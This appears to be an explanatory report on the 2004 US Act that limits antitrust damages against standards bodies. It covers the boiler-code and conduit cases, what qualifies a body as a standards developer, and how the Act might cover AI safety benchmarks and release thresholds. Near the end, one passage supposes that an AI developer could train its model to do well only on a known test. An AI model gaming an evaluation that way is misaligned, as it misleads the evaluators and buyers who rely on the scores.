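# The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 and AI Safety Bodies

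## Why Congress limited antitrust damages against standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 (the 2004 Act) is a United States law that lowers the antitrust risk for private organizations that write technical standards. It covers voluntary consensus standards, which nobody is legally bound to follow and which are written through open procedures that no single interest dominates. The Act gives two main protections to an organization that meets its definition of a standards developer. Courts must weigh the real effects of the organization's standards work on competition before ruling that work illegal. If the organization has notified the government of the work, a private plaintiff who wins can collect only the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The 2004 Act amended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 (the 1993 Act),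 which already gave similar protection to companies that cooperate on research and production.

### Why a standard is an antitrust matter

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute underlying US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. People who write a standard are often competitors, and they agree on what a product should be. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003) quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning that such an agreement is also an implied promise not to make, sell or buy products that fall outside it. A standard can shut out a rival's product, take away something that some customers want, or make it easier for a few large sellers to watch one another's prices.

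Most standards do more good than harm to competition, and antitrust law has long recognized this. The committee relied on the economist David Teece, who pointed out that bolts need nuts and computers need software. He said that when products from different makers fit together, buyers can compare them, new firms can enter more easily and sellers have to compete harder on price. In a 1988 case about cast-iron pipe, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that if a standard hurts a competitor only because it has made information cheaper or a product better, that harm is not "unreasonably anticompetitive".

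Courts use two tests to separate lawful agreements from unlawful ones. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price fixing and the division of territories between competitors, without examining their effects. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The House Judiciary Committee acknowledged that by 2003 courts were already judging standard-setting under the rule of reason, so on this point the 2004 Act mostly wrote existing practice into statute.

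Damages were the greater concern. Both the government and anyone whose business is injured by a violation can enforce the antitrust laws, and a private plaintiff who wins normally receives treble damages, or three times the proven loss. Congress tripled the damages to punish and deter violators and to make difficult, expensive lawsuits worth bringing. A company that has profited from a conspiracy may be able to pay such an award out of its gains, but a nonprofit standards body usually has no such gains. One witness who asked Congress for relief said that standards bodies also cannot buy insurance against antitrust damages.

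### The boiler code case

Standards committees recruit experts from the industries they write standards for, so members' employers may have a stake in the outcome. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), considers this acceptable, even valuable, if the committee is balanced and its members disclose their interests. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, ASCE cites the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), which advocates of the 2004 Act also had in mind.

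The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that publishes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted. One section of the code covers low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel supply when the water in a boiler falls too low, so that the boiler does not burn dry or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a different design. Boiling water surges and bubbles, and can seem to drop below a sensor when the level is safe, so Hydrolevel's cutoff waited briefly before acting. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer.

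John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this section of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code, and worded it to draw a "no". Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. As was routine, ASME's staff secretary forwarded the letter to Hardin, who could answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. Hardin wrote the reply, and the secretary signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

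The reply warned that a time delay left no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court later pointed out that an installer could solve this by mounting the device a little higher. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 the ASME committee wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers continued to resist the product. ASME investigated internally and concluded that its officials had behaved properly, but it did not discover James's part in the letter. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

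Hydrolevel sued ASME, the insurer and the conglomerate ITT, which had bought McDonnell & Miller. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the jury awarded $3.3 million before trebling. The trial court entered a $7.5 million judgment against ASME, whose annual operating budget was a little over $12 million. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation.

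ASME argued in the Supreme Court that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted for their own employers and against the society's interests. Six justices ruled against it, five of them on the broad ground that an organization is liable for antitrust violations its agents commit with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably take them to be speaking for it. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers and that the threat of liability would push it to do so. If a standards body were liable only for acts it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its committees. Blackmun could also point out that ASME had begun publishing its code interpretations after the affair and correcting the ones that turned out to be wrong.

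Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the rule of apparent authority was unfair and likely to backfire. ASME had gained nothing from the fraud, yet it faced a far larger bill than the companies responsible. It received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell suggested that it might stop answering them to protect itself. Blackmun replied that plaintiffs would generally rather face a rich corporation before a jury than a sympathetic nonprofit. Two decades later, Congress left the rule unchanged but acted on Powell's other complaint, the size of the award.

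### Packed meetings and buried tanks

ASME's officers had carried out the scheme against Hydrolevel, but in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the trouble came from a standards body's members. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law with little or no change. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the next edition also allow plastic, and an NFPA panel agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

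Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the steel business to pack the meeting. Together they signed up 230 new NFPA members to vote against plastic conduit and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and travel. Allied Tube's own 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke to explain why they opposed the proposal. It lost 394 to 390. NFPA's board turned down Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had not broken the association's rules, although it had got around them.

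Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube and originally NFPA as well (U.S. District Court, 1983). The committee's 2003 report reverses the parties, describing Allied Tube as the plastic maker that brought the case and won, but the opinions clearly show that Indian Head was the plaintiff. Only Allied Tube's liability was at issue in the Supreme Court. A jury applying the rule of reason had found that Allied Tube subverted the consensus process, though it also found that the company acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There was some scientific basis for the worry that burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes. The jury set damages at $3.8 million before trebling.

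The trial judge threw out the verdict. Antitrust law does not apply to people who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors, and the judge thought NFPA was enough like a legislature for the same immunity to apply. The appeals court disagreed, and so did the U.S. Supreme Court, by seven votes to two. No government had given NFPA official authority, and some of the people voting on its code stood to gain from keeping competitors out. The majority reasoned that the law tolerates rivals setting standards together only on the understanding that they will do so in a nonpartisan way. Following the association's rules was no defense where those rules failed to stop members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

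The third dispute was recent when Congress took up the bill. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered owners of underground storage tanks to upgrade, replace or remove them by 1998, and it asked the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) for new ways to assess tanks more than ten years old. Firms that inspected and lined tanks under the existing method fought the project. With the agency's full backing, ASTM approved a standard that raised the number of accepted methods from one to four. After six years in the process, the opponents filed an antitrust suit against ASTM and two other defendants. The parties agreed to a sealed settlement in early 2002.

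This account comes from the House Judiciary Committee, which was arguing for the bill. The settlement doesn't show how strong the claim was or whether ASTM paid anything. Still, the tank suit fits the committee's argument better than the two famous precedents do. Hydrolevel and Indian Head had each suffered real abuse of a standards process and convinced a jury of it. According to the committee, the tank inspectors had lost a fair argument and then sued, so ASTM had to defend a standard that opened up the market.

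### From research ventures to standards

Congress already had a model for the remedy in the National Cooperative Research Act, which it passed in 1984 out of concern that antitrust law was discouraging useful joint research. The act required courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, limited private plaintiffs to actual rather than triple damages if the venture had notified the government, and set special rules on legal fees. In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but it still did not mention standards bodies.

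The government then began to depend much more heavily on those bodies. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directed federal agencies to use private consensus standards, wherever practicable, instead of writing their own. Private standards went on to replace thousands of government ones, and by 2003 the Defense Department alone had adopted more than 9,000 for its purchasing. Congress found in the 2004 Act that this change could expose private bodies to antitrust suits for writing standards the government uses, although agencies that write their own are generally safe from such suits (Congressional Record, 2004).

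Representative James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in March 2003 with the committee's senior Democrat, John Conyers, among the cosponsors. All three witnesses at the only House hearing, on April 9, supported it. The hearing transcript, *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (House Judiciary Committee, 2003), shows that James Shannon, the president of NFPA, made most of the argument. He said that competitors who lose a fight over a standard sue each other and routinely add the standards body to the suit, because the prospect of treble damages might frighten it into contributing to a settlement.

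Shannon said that about ten years earlier, a man in the Atlanta area had proposed that an NFPA standard adopt his method for a hydraulic calculation. After a committee rejected the proposal, he used none of NFPA's internal appeals, and a couple of years later he sued the association and the committee's members. When Shannon met him and asked what NFPA had done wrong, the man said it had done nothing wrong, and his lawyer explained that they were looking for deep pockets. The man dropped NFPA from the case, but by then it had spent more than $200,000. Shannon added that no court had ever found NFPA liable for an antitrust violation. He thought there was a good case for full immunity but asked only for the protection research ventures already had.

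David Karmol spoke for the American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies but writes no standards itself. He argued that these bodies were now doing work that government agencies had once done, and deserved some of the government's protection from lawsuits. As far as he knew, nobody had ever named the institute itself in an antitrust case. Earl Everett, who enforced safety codes for Georgia, said that states have neither the money nor the expertise to write such codes themselves, and that without shared codes a product built for one state might fail another's rules. He did not discuss antitrust.

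Nobody testified against the bill. When the committee took it up in May 2003, Representative Robert Scott of Virginia asked how a group that was doing its job could be liable. Sensenbrenner answered that people who disliked a standard might have a claim, and that the bill would limit them to the losses they could prove. The committee approved it by voice vote without amendment. The House passed it that year. The Senate then added a sentence stating that a standards developer does not include the parties participating in it. It also added a separate title that raised the maximum prison term for antitrust crimes from three years to ten. On June 2, 2004, the House accepted the Senate's version, and again no speaker opposed it. President George W. Bush signed it on June 22, according to the Justice Department (2004), although the statute's official short title carries the year 2003.

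Because no opponent was present, some weak points in the case went unexamined. Congress found that standards bodies do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations in their work. That is partly fair, but Blackmun had already answered that ASME drew fees, prestige and influence from its codes, and that the violation could not have happened without those codes. Nobody took up his argument that heavy liability makes standards bodies supervise their volunteers, or asked whether single damages would do so equally well. The evidence of harm was also thin. Shannon's $200,000 was spent defending a claim that NFPA never had to pay, and a cap on damages does not directly reduce such costs. It can only discourage nuisance suits, helped by the Act's provision for recovering legal fees from a plaintiff who sues unreasonably or in bad faith.

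Congress had standards for boilers, conduit and fuel tanks in mind, but rival companies now also write shared tests and practices for artificial intelligence. MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium that publishes benchmarks for the speed and, more recently, the safety of AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop safety practices for the most capable models. A developer whose product scores badly on a shared benchmark, or does not conform to a shared practice, could claim that its competitors had agreed to shut it out of the market, much as Hydrolevel did. Whether the standards body could face treble damages would then depend partly on whether the 2004 Act covers it.

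## Which organizations and activities the Act covers

The 2004 Act protects an organization only if it meets the definition of a standards developer in 15 U.S.C. 4301(a)(8). The amended *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2004) defines this as a domestic or international organization that "plans, develops, establishes, or coordinates voluntary consensus standards". Its procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals, and consensus. They must also be consistent with Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy on federal use of private standards.

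The opening words of the definition exclude few bodies. The four verbs are alternatives, so a group that only coordinates other people's work on standards can qualify. The organization doesn't have to be a nonprofit, though Congress clearly had nonprofits in mind. Its findings, in the notes to Title 15 of the US Code, describe hundreds of nonprofit bodies that rely on thousands of volunteers. The House Judiciary Committee reasoned that nonprofits "serving a cross-section of an industry" were unlikely to behave anticompetitively. An AI body will usually have more trouble meeting the definition's procedural requirements.

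### A definition tied to a 1998 document

Congress did not define the five attributes in the statute and relied on the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (1998) for their meaning. The circular lists the same five attributes but defines only consensus. When commenters asked the office to also explain balance, openness and due process, it replied that the existing definition was sufficient. The office wrote the circular for federal agencies, which needed to know when to use private standards and which standards bodies to join, and left them to judge particular bodies themselves.

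Congress also tied the definition of a standards developer to one version of the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, dated February 10, 1998. (The findings give February 18 for the same revision, and the Federal Register printed it on February 19.) In January 2016 the office replaced that version with *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which defined all five attributes and became the policy for federal agencies, but the Act's definition still depends on the 1998 text.

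A court may consult the 2016 version, but the Act does not require the court to follow it. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), filed in a lawsuit over balance at a cybersecurity testing group, uses the Act's findings, its legislative history and the 2016 revision as guidance on terms that the 1998 text leaves undefined. The argument for using the 2016 revision is strongest for balance, because the budget office explained in 2016 that it intended its definition to be consistent with the 1998 circular and with the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The argument is weaker wherever the office added a new condition in 2016, since Congress could not have had that condition in mind in 2004. The findings are a safer guide because Congress enacted them together with the definition. The court left the question open because it decided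 the case on other grounds, as *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development* (Baron and Larouche, 2019) explains.

### Consensus standards and industry standards

The 1998 circular defines a standard broadly, to include rules, conditions and guidelines for products and the processes that produce them, along with related management practices. The definition also covers definitions of terms, classifications, measurements of quality, and test methods, so a procedure for testing whether a model gives dangerous instructions would count as a standard. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, which would probably include a company's statement of its AI principles.

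Under the 1998 text, a standard is also a voluntary consensus standard only if a voluntary consensus standards body, meaning one with the five attributes, developed or adopted it. The Office of Management and Budget put industry standards, company standards and de facto standards in a separate category, for work done in the private sector "but not in the full consensus process". Technical quality and popularity do not affect this classification. If three large AI developers agree on a safety test and the rest of the industry starts using it, they have produced an industry standard or a de facto one. Government use would not change its category, because the circular allows agencies to write private non-consensus standards into their regulations.

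The words "or adopted" allow the Act to apply to documents that were first drafted elsewhere. A few companies could draft a test and submit it to a qualifying body, which could adopt it after going through its own open process. The Act would then protect the adopting body's work on the test, but not the companies' earlier drafting unless their group also met the definition.

The 1998 circular also requires that the owners of relevant intellectual property have agreed to make it available to all interested parties without discrimination, either free or for a reasonable royalty. Several commenters objected to this language and several supported it. The budget office kept it and noted that copyright holders could still collect fair royalties. In 2016 the office reworded the condition to cover patented technology and the people who implement a standard. It also asked standards bodies for clear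 rules on disclosing and licensing patents. The older wording could be more demanding for an AI benchmark, since "intellectual property" may include copyright in the test data or the scoring software. A member that contributed a dataset and then refused to license it to a rival could put the benchmark's status at risk.

### Openness, due process, appeals and consensus

Most of the practical detail about the attributes comes from the findings and ANSI's rules. Congress found that the circular's principles provide for notice to everyone known to be affected, a chance to take part, and ready access to essential information about proposed and final standards. ANSI's Essential Requirements (2025) set more exact conditions for the bodies it accredits. Participation must be open to anyone with a direct and material interest. A body may not set undue financial barriers, make a committee vote depend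 on membership in any organization, or unreasonably restrict voting to people with technical qualifications. In February 2026, ANSI (2026) confirmed that these rules remained in effect unchanged.

An open body needs a rule that admits affected outsiders, and it must announce new projects publicly and give those outsiders some influence. A consortium that gives votes only to companies paying a large annual fee would fail ANSI's test. It might argue that it meets the statute's test, because the 1998 circular has no rule about fees, but the findings would count against it if the fee kept affected parties out.

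Access to information is especially hard to provide for AI benchmarks, because evaluators often keep test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. A body could publish its test method, scoring rules and some sample questions, and hold back the rest. Neither version of the circular has a rule for this, and a developer with a poor score could object that the body withheld questions.

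Due process means, at a minimum, that affected people can state a position and have the body consider it. The Office of Management and Budget described it in 2016 as public written procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' views and objections, and an impartial way of resolving conflicts. The office's first draft would have required "full access" to those views, but commenters thought this impractical, and the office explained that it only wanted a record good enough for resolving objections and appeals. So a standards developer should be able to produce its drafts, the comments it received and its answers to them. A group that releases a safety practice without first circulating a draft to outsiders will have few of these records.

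A standards body needs an appeals process in place before anyone has to use it. ANSI requires accredited bodies to provide a realistic and readily available way to appeal on procedure, with a prompt written decision and, if there is a fee, a way to request a waiver. They do not have to hear appeals on technical merits, but a complaint that a technical issue never got a fair hearing counts as procedural. The Act's findings are broader, referring to a right to appeal "an adverse decision" without limiting it to procedure. The usefulness of an appeal also depends on the body's rules. Indian Head's appeal failed because the steel companies had stayed within them.

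Consensus is the only attribute that the 1998 circular defines, and it means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The body must consider all comments fairly, try to resolve objections, and tell each objector what it did about the objection and why. It must also let members change their votes after reading the comments. The budget office declined to add a requirement that there be no sustained opposition, so a body can reach consensus even if a minority keeps objecting.

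ANSI gives an example of a voting rule that a body could use to show consensus. A majority of the committee must return ballots, including abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. The vote is only part of the evidence, and the Justice Department warned in 2019 that one group with overwhelming voting power could clear a 70 percent threshold without real agreement among the different interests. The Department therefore considered balance among those interests particularly critical, since people who already agree have little use for the right to object or appeal.

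### Balance on a 12-seat committee

Congress found that balancing interests keeps standards work from being "dominated by any single group of interested persons". Baron and Larouche trace the practice of balancing interests to the International Association for Testing Materials, founded in 1898, which wanted its technical committees split almost equally between producers and consumers.

Under ANSI's customary thresholds for balance, no interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes safety-related standards, or a majority on a committee that writes other standards. The limits apply to the group that votes on the standard, which ANSI calls the consensus body, so an AI consortium in which most members are developers could still have a balanced committee. The AARST Consortium on National Standards' *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026),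 for example, applies the one-third limit to committees that write radon standards.

Suppose an AI standards body has a committee of 12, drawn from companies that develop models, businesses that use them, independent evaluators and academics. No category may have more than four seats if the standard is safety-related, or more than six if it is not.

| Developers | Users | Evaluators | Academics | Safety-related standard | Other standard |
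|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Over the limit | Within the limit |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Over the limit | Over the limit |

A benchmark of processing speed would fall under the looser limit. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons looks safety-related, so a careful body would apply the stricter limit.

The thresholds affect how much control developers have under ANSI's sample voting rule. If all 12 members vote yes or no, a standard needs eight approvals. Four developers can neither pass nor block it by themselves, while six can block it but not pass it. Abstentions weaken these protections. If six of the other eight members abstain and two vote no, four developers can approve a standard by four votes to two.

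It can be hard to decide which category a member belongs in. ANSI's rules classify members by the business interests of their employers or of the sponsors they represent. Members must also disclose outside funding so that the body can decide whether it affects their category. If an AI company pays for one of the academics to take part, the body may have to count that person as a developer. The committee in the first row would then have five developers, or 42 percent, and would exceed the safety limit. A similar question arises for an evaluator that earns most of its income from testing AI companies' models. The body also cannot split developers into "open-model" and "closed-model" companies to give them eight seats, because ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance requirement.

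A committee that misses ANSI's numerical thresholds for balance doesn't automatically fail the balance requirement. ANSI calls the thresholds historical criteria and can approve a different formula, but it requires a body that lacks balance to seek out the missing groups. It treats dominance separately, as influence that prevents fair consideration of other viewpoints, and tests for it only if an affected party alleges it in writing.

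Baron and Larouche argue that the Justice Department put too much weight on membership numbers. If developers greatly outnumber evaluators in an industry, a body might reach numerical balance only by turning developers away, which would make it less open. They would also accept a process in which every interest can take part and the body must resolve well-founded objections, or a rule that each category must approve the standard separately. They think balance is meant to protect groups that deal with each other, such as producers and users, and does not require equal representation for rival technologies. Under this reading, an AI body would have to include businesses that buy models and evaluators that test them, but would not have to give each competing developer a seat.

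This reading fits the history and works better for lopsided industries. For a body designing its procedures from scratch, though, the numerical limits are an easy precaution. A judge can check them easily, and they come from rules that the budget office considered when it defined balance in 2016.

### Accreditation as evidence

A body does not need ANSI accreditation to qualify, and the Act doesn't mention it. In 1998 a few commenters asked the Office of Management and Budget to recognize ANSI as the means of identifying voluntary consensus standards bodies. The office refused because it was setting out general principles and expected agencies to judge individual organizations. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, which write many of the internet's technical standards, have not sought accreditation, but Baron and Larouche find that they follow a principle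 of balance in practice.

Accreditation is still useful evidence. ANSI reviews an applicant's written procedures, invites public comment on them, and later audits whether the body follows them. While the budget office was considering its revision of the circular, the Essential Patent Blog reported ANSI's view that a body meeting the Essential Requirements would also meet the office's proposed definition. Baron and Larouche counted 14,365 private standards that federal regulations had incorporated by 2016, excluding those from single companies, governments and foreign or international bodies. At least 11,276 of these came from ANSI-accredited organizations. They found none from a body with "consortium" in its name. These counts reflect regulators' choices, and a body without accreditation may still satisfy the Act, but it would have to show this without a familiar credential. The Justice Department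 has argued that the organization should bear the burden of proving that it qualifies, which would make accreditation more valuable.

ANSI accreditation covers only the procedures that ANSI has reviewed. A body that uses several sets of procedures must submit each set separately. If an accredited body published an AI safety guide through a faster process open only to its members, its accreditation would be little help in defending that guide.

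### What counts as standards development activity

An organization that qualifies as a standards developer is protected only for standards development activity, which the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines as action the developer takes to write, issue, revise, interpret or otherwise maintain a voluntary consensus standard. The definition also includes using such a standard to assess conformity and actions on the developer's own intellectual property policies. It does not list lobbying, general research, publicity or the exchange of AI security incident reports, though a developer could argue that it needed particular incident reports to write a standard.

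Because the Act counts interpreting a standard as standards development activity, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers could now argue that its letter in the boiler code case was covered. But the Justice Department noted in 2019 that protection may also depend on whether the particular activity followed the required procedures. Officials with a stake in the outcome had controlled the letter, so a court might well find that it did not qualify.

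Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets specified requirements. In 1998 the budget office left the term undefined and deferred to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The office's 2016 definition includes testing, inspection, certification and a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms. A laboratory that tests products but plays no part in planning, writing or coordinating standards is not a standards developer, so the Act does not protect it, even when the laboratory uses a voluntary consensus standard.

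Section 4301(c) then removes three kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information among competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standards work or conformity assessment reasonably requires it;
- agreements or other conduct that would allocate a market with a competitor;
- agreements or conspiracies that would set or restrain the price of any good or service.

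Only the rule on commercial information has an exception for necessity. Members of an AI committee might need to know roughly what a proposed test costs to run, since smaller developers could not use a test they cannot afford. They would not need one another's profit margins or marketing plans. The ban on price restraints has no such exception, and it may conflict with the protection for patent policies. If a standards organization adopted a policy that capped royalties, a patent owner could argue that the cap restrains prices, even though the organization would call it an intellectual property policy. The Act's text does not settle which description prevails.

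The list of exclusions in section 4301(c) covers price fixing and market allocation but does not name boycotts. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing in 2003, James Shannon of the National Fire Protection Association had testified that the definition would never include price fixing, boycotts or the division of territories. A plaintiff who says that a standard shut its product out of the market is often alleging something close to a boycott, so the omission favors standards developers in the kind of dispute they are most likely to face.

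### Four AI outputs

A benchmark is the easiest of the four to fit within the Act because it is a test method, which the 1998 circular includes among its standards. If a body develops the benchmark through a process with all five attributes, the Act protects writing and updating it. Whether the Act also covers the ranking of models that often accompanies a benchmark is less certain. Checking that a company ran the test correctly looks like conformity assessment, because the body compares the run with specified requirements, but publishing a list of scores with no pass mark doesn't show that any model meets a requirement. A low-ranked developer may object to the ranking more than to the test, and the body would have to argue that publishing the ranking was part of issuing or maintaining the benchmark.

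Guidelines for processes and management can be standards too, so a best-practice report on testing a model before release could qualify on its subject, but such reports usually fail on procedure. If a group's staff interview member companies and publish what they learned, they have described an industry practice, not developed a voluntary consensus standard. To do that, the group would have to let users, evaluators and other affected parties help write the report, answer their objections and offer an appeal. Stating the practices precisely enough to check whether a company follows them would also help, although the circular accepts guidelines as well as firm requirements.

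The Act protects a certification scheme only if the scheme rests on a voluntary consensus standard. A qualifying developer engages in conformity assessment when it certifies AI systems against such a standard. If it instead uses criteria that its staff or largest members wrote privately, it is not using "such standard", even if the criteria are stricter. To protect competition among testers, ANSI's rules let an accredited body require independent testing for safety reasons but not dictate which laboratory does it. The Act would not protect an agreement among rival certifiers on what to charge, because it excludes price restraints.

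The hardest case is a threshold for delaying release, meaning a level of dangerous capability at which developers hold back a model until they have added safeguards. Much of this can be an ordinary standard. A body can specify how to measure the capability, sort the results into levels and list the safeguards that a model at each level needs. A model without those safeguards would not conform to the standard, just as a boiler without the right fuel cutoff does not conform to the boiler code. Each company would decide for itself how to respond.

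If the companies also promise one another to withhold nonconforming models, they have agreed on when to compete. Section 4301(c) does not expressly exclude agreements to limit output, but the corresponding list for joint ventures excludes agreements that restrict production or marketing outside the venture. A standards developer could therefore argue that Congress knew how to write such a limit and left it out of section 4301(c). That argument would help only the developer, because the promise would be the companies' own act and the definition of a standards developer excludes participants. If the companies also took turns releasing models or divided up customers while they waited, they would be allocating a market. Sharing planned release dates would also be risky, because a committee doesn't need them to decide what makes a model dangerous.

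## Rule-of-reason treatment and its test in NSS Labs v. Symantec

A standards developer gets the Act's first protection without applying for it. The U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 4302, forbids courts to treat a developer's standards development activity as illegal per se. They must decide whether the conduct was reasonable, considering everything relevant to competition. The rule applies to suits under federal antitrust law and any similar state law, so a plaintiff can't avoid it by suing under a state statute such as California's Cartwright Act.

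Section 4302 contains no filing requirement. In the purpose clause of the 1993 Act, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, Congress listed the rule of reason and the limit on damages as separate benefits and tied only the limit on damages to notification. A developer that has never filed a notification still gets the rule of reason, but it risks treble damages if it loses.

The section directs courts to consider markets for research and development as well as markets for products, processes and services. A 1993 amendment added that courts should consider worldwide capacity, where appropriate, when they define a market. This could help an AI safety body, because counting foreign developers or evaluators would enlarge the market and reduce the members' share of it.

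### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff must prove much more under the rule of reason than under the per se rule, where proof of the forbidden agreement is enough. *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019) lists four elements that a plaintiff must plead: a conspiracy, an intent to harm or restrain competition, actual injury to competition, and an "antitrust injury" to the plaintiff.

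To show injury to competition, a plaintiff almost always has to define a market and show that the defendants have power in it. The market includes the product at issue and whatever buyers could reasonably use instead. The plaintiff's own loss must also result from whatever made the conduct unlawful. A claim will fail if the plaintiff shows that it lost business but not that competition suffered.

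If a firm that tests AI models claimed that a benchmark body had shut it out, the firm would have to identify the services that compete with its own, which might include academic benchmarks and developers' in-house testing. It would then have to show that the companies behind the benchmark had power in that market. Proof that the firm lost its contracts after the body adopted the benchmark would not be enough.

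The rule of reason is not immunity, however. Indian Head won its jury verdict over plastic conduit under this test.

### How much section 4302 adds

The section changes little for most standards work because courts were already applying the rule of reason. They have also applied it to conduct the Act does not cover. In *Analogix Semiconductor v. Silicon Image* (2008), a federal judge in California applied it to alleged agreements among a standards body's members, reasoning that such bodies often help competition on balance.

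Section 4302 could matter more in a dispute over a group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with someone. The Supreme Court has acknowledged that group boycotts cause more confusion than any other part of the per se doctrine. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it described the kind of boycott that deserves per se treatment as one that cuts the victim off from something it needs to compete, by companies that dominate their market and have no plausible argument that their conduct makes the market more efficient or competitive. A court can apply the per se rule even if one of these features is missing.

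A standards body accused of organizing a boycott therefore can't be sure which test a court will choose. If the body qualifies as a standards developer, the rule of reason should apply under section 4302, since the Act's list of excluded conduct does not name boycotts. But the body first has to establish that it qualifies, and NSS Labs v. Symantec, a dispute over security software, showed how hard that can be.

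### A testing firm sues its standards body

NSS Labs, a company in Austin, Texas, tested "endpoint protection" software, which defends laptops, phones and other devices against attack. It ran public tests comparing competing products and sold the results to users and vendors. It also ran private tests for individual vendors, examining their products under nondisclosure agreements.

NSS Labs belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit that began work in 2008. SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again* reported that AMTSO had 51 members and was open to academics, reviewers and publications as well as vendors and testers. Vendors outnumbered testers three to one, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Gets Involved in Antitrust Case Against Symantec and Others* (2019).

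In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a testing standard that required testers to disclose their test plans to vendors in advance but did not prescribe any method of testing. NSS Labs objected that vendors could then tailor their products to the threats they knew would be tested, so that buyers would see good scores for products with serious defects. AMTSO wrote in the standard's foreword that poor testing protocols cost vendors money and drew effort away from detecting threats, and that tests were more likely to be fair if testers and vendors discussed the product and the method.

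Both arguments could apply to AI. A developer that knows how an evaluator will test for a dangerous capability could train its model to do well on that test alone. It could also point out that the evaluator has misconfigured the model and will get a meaningless result.

NSS Labs alleged that the standard was part of a boycott. It said the chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, a security vendor, organized a meeting of vendors at a San Francisco conference in February 2017. According to NSS Labs, the vendors agreed that AMTSO would adopt testing standards and that they would refuse to deal with any tester that didn't follow them. It said they also agreed to license their software on terms that barred customers from letting anyone use it for comparative tests.

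Soon after AMTSO adopted the standard, Mark Kennedy of Symantec, another vendor, emailed the members to say that Symantec would use the standard for all its privately commissioned tests and would not deal with a testing company that did not follow it. Two days later, other vendors made similar announcements at an AMTSO meeting in Portland, Oregon. In September, AMTSO's president published a blog post that strongly encouraged all testers to adopt the standard.

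NSS Labs refused to follow AMTSO's testing standard. On September 18, 2018, it sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under the Sherman Act and the Cartwright Act. It pleaded each of its theories under both the per se rule and the rule of reason. Symantec responded by publicly calling NSS Labs' methods opaque and its public tests "pay to play".

CrowdStrike left the case in May 2019 through a confidential settlement that also ended its other lawsuits with NSS Labs. The two companies had been fighting over a 2017 report in which NSS Labs rated CrowdStrike's Falcon product poorly. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS Labs retracted those results, admitted they were incomplete and apologized. The retraction gives some support to the vendors' complaint about careless testing, but it does not show that they needed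 to see every test plan in advance.

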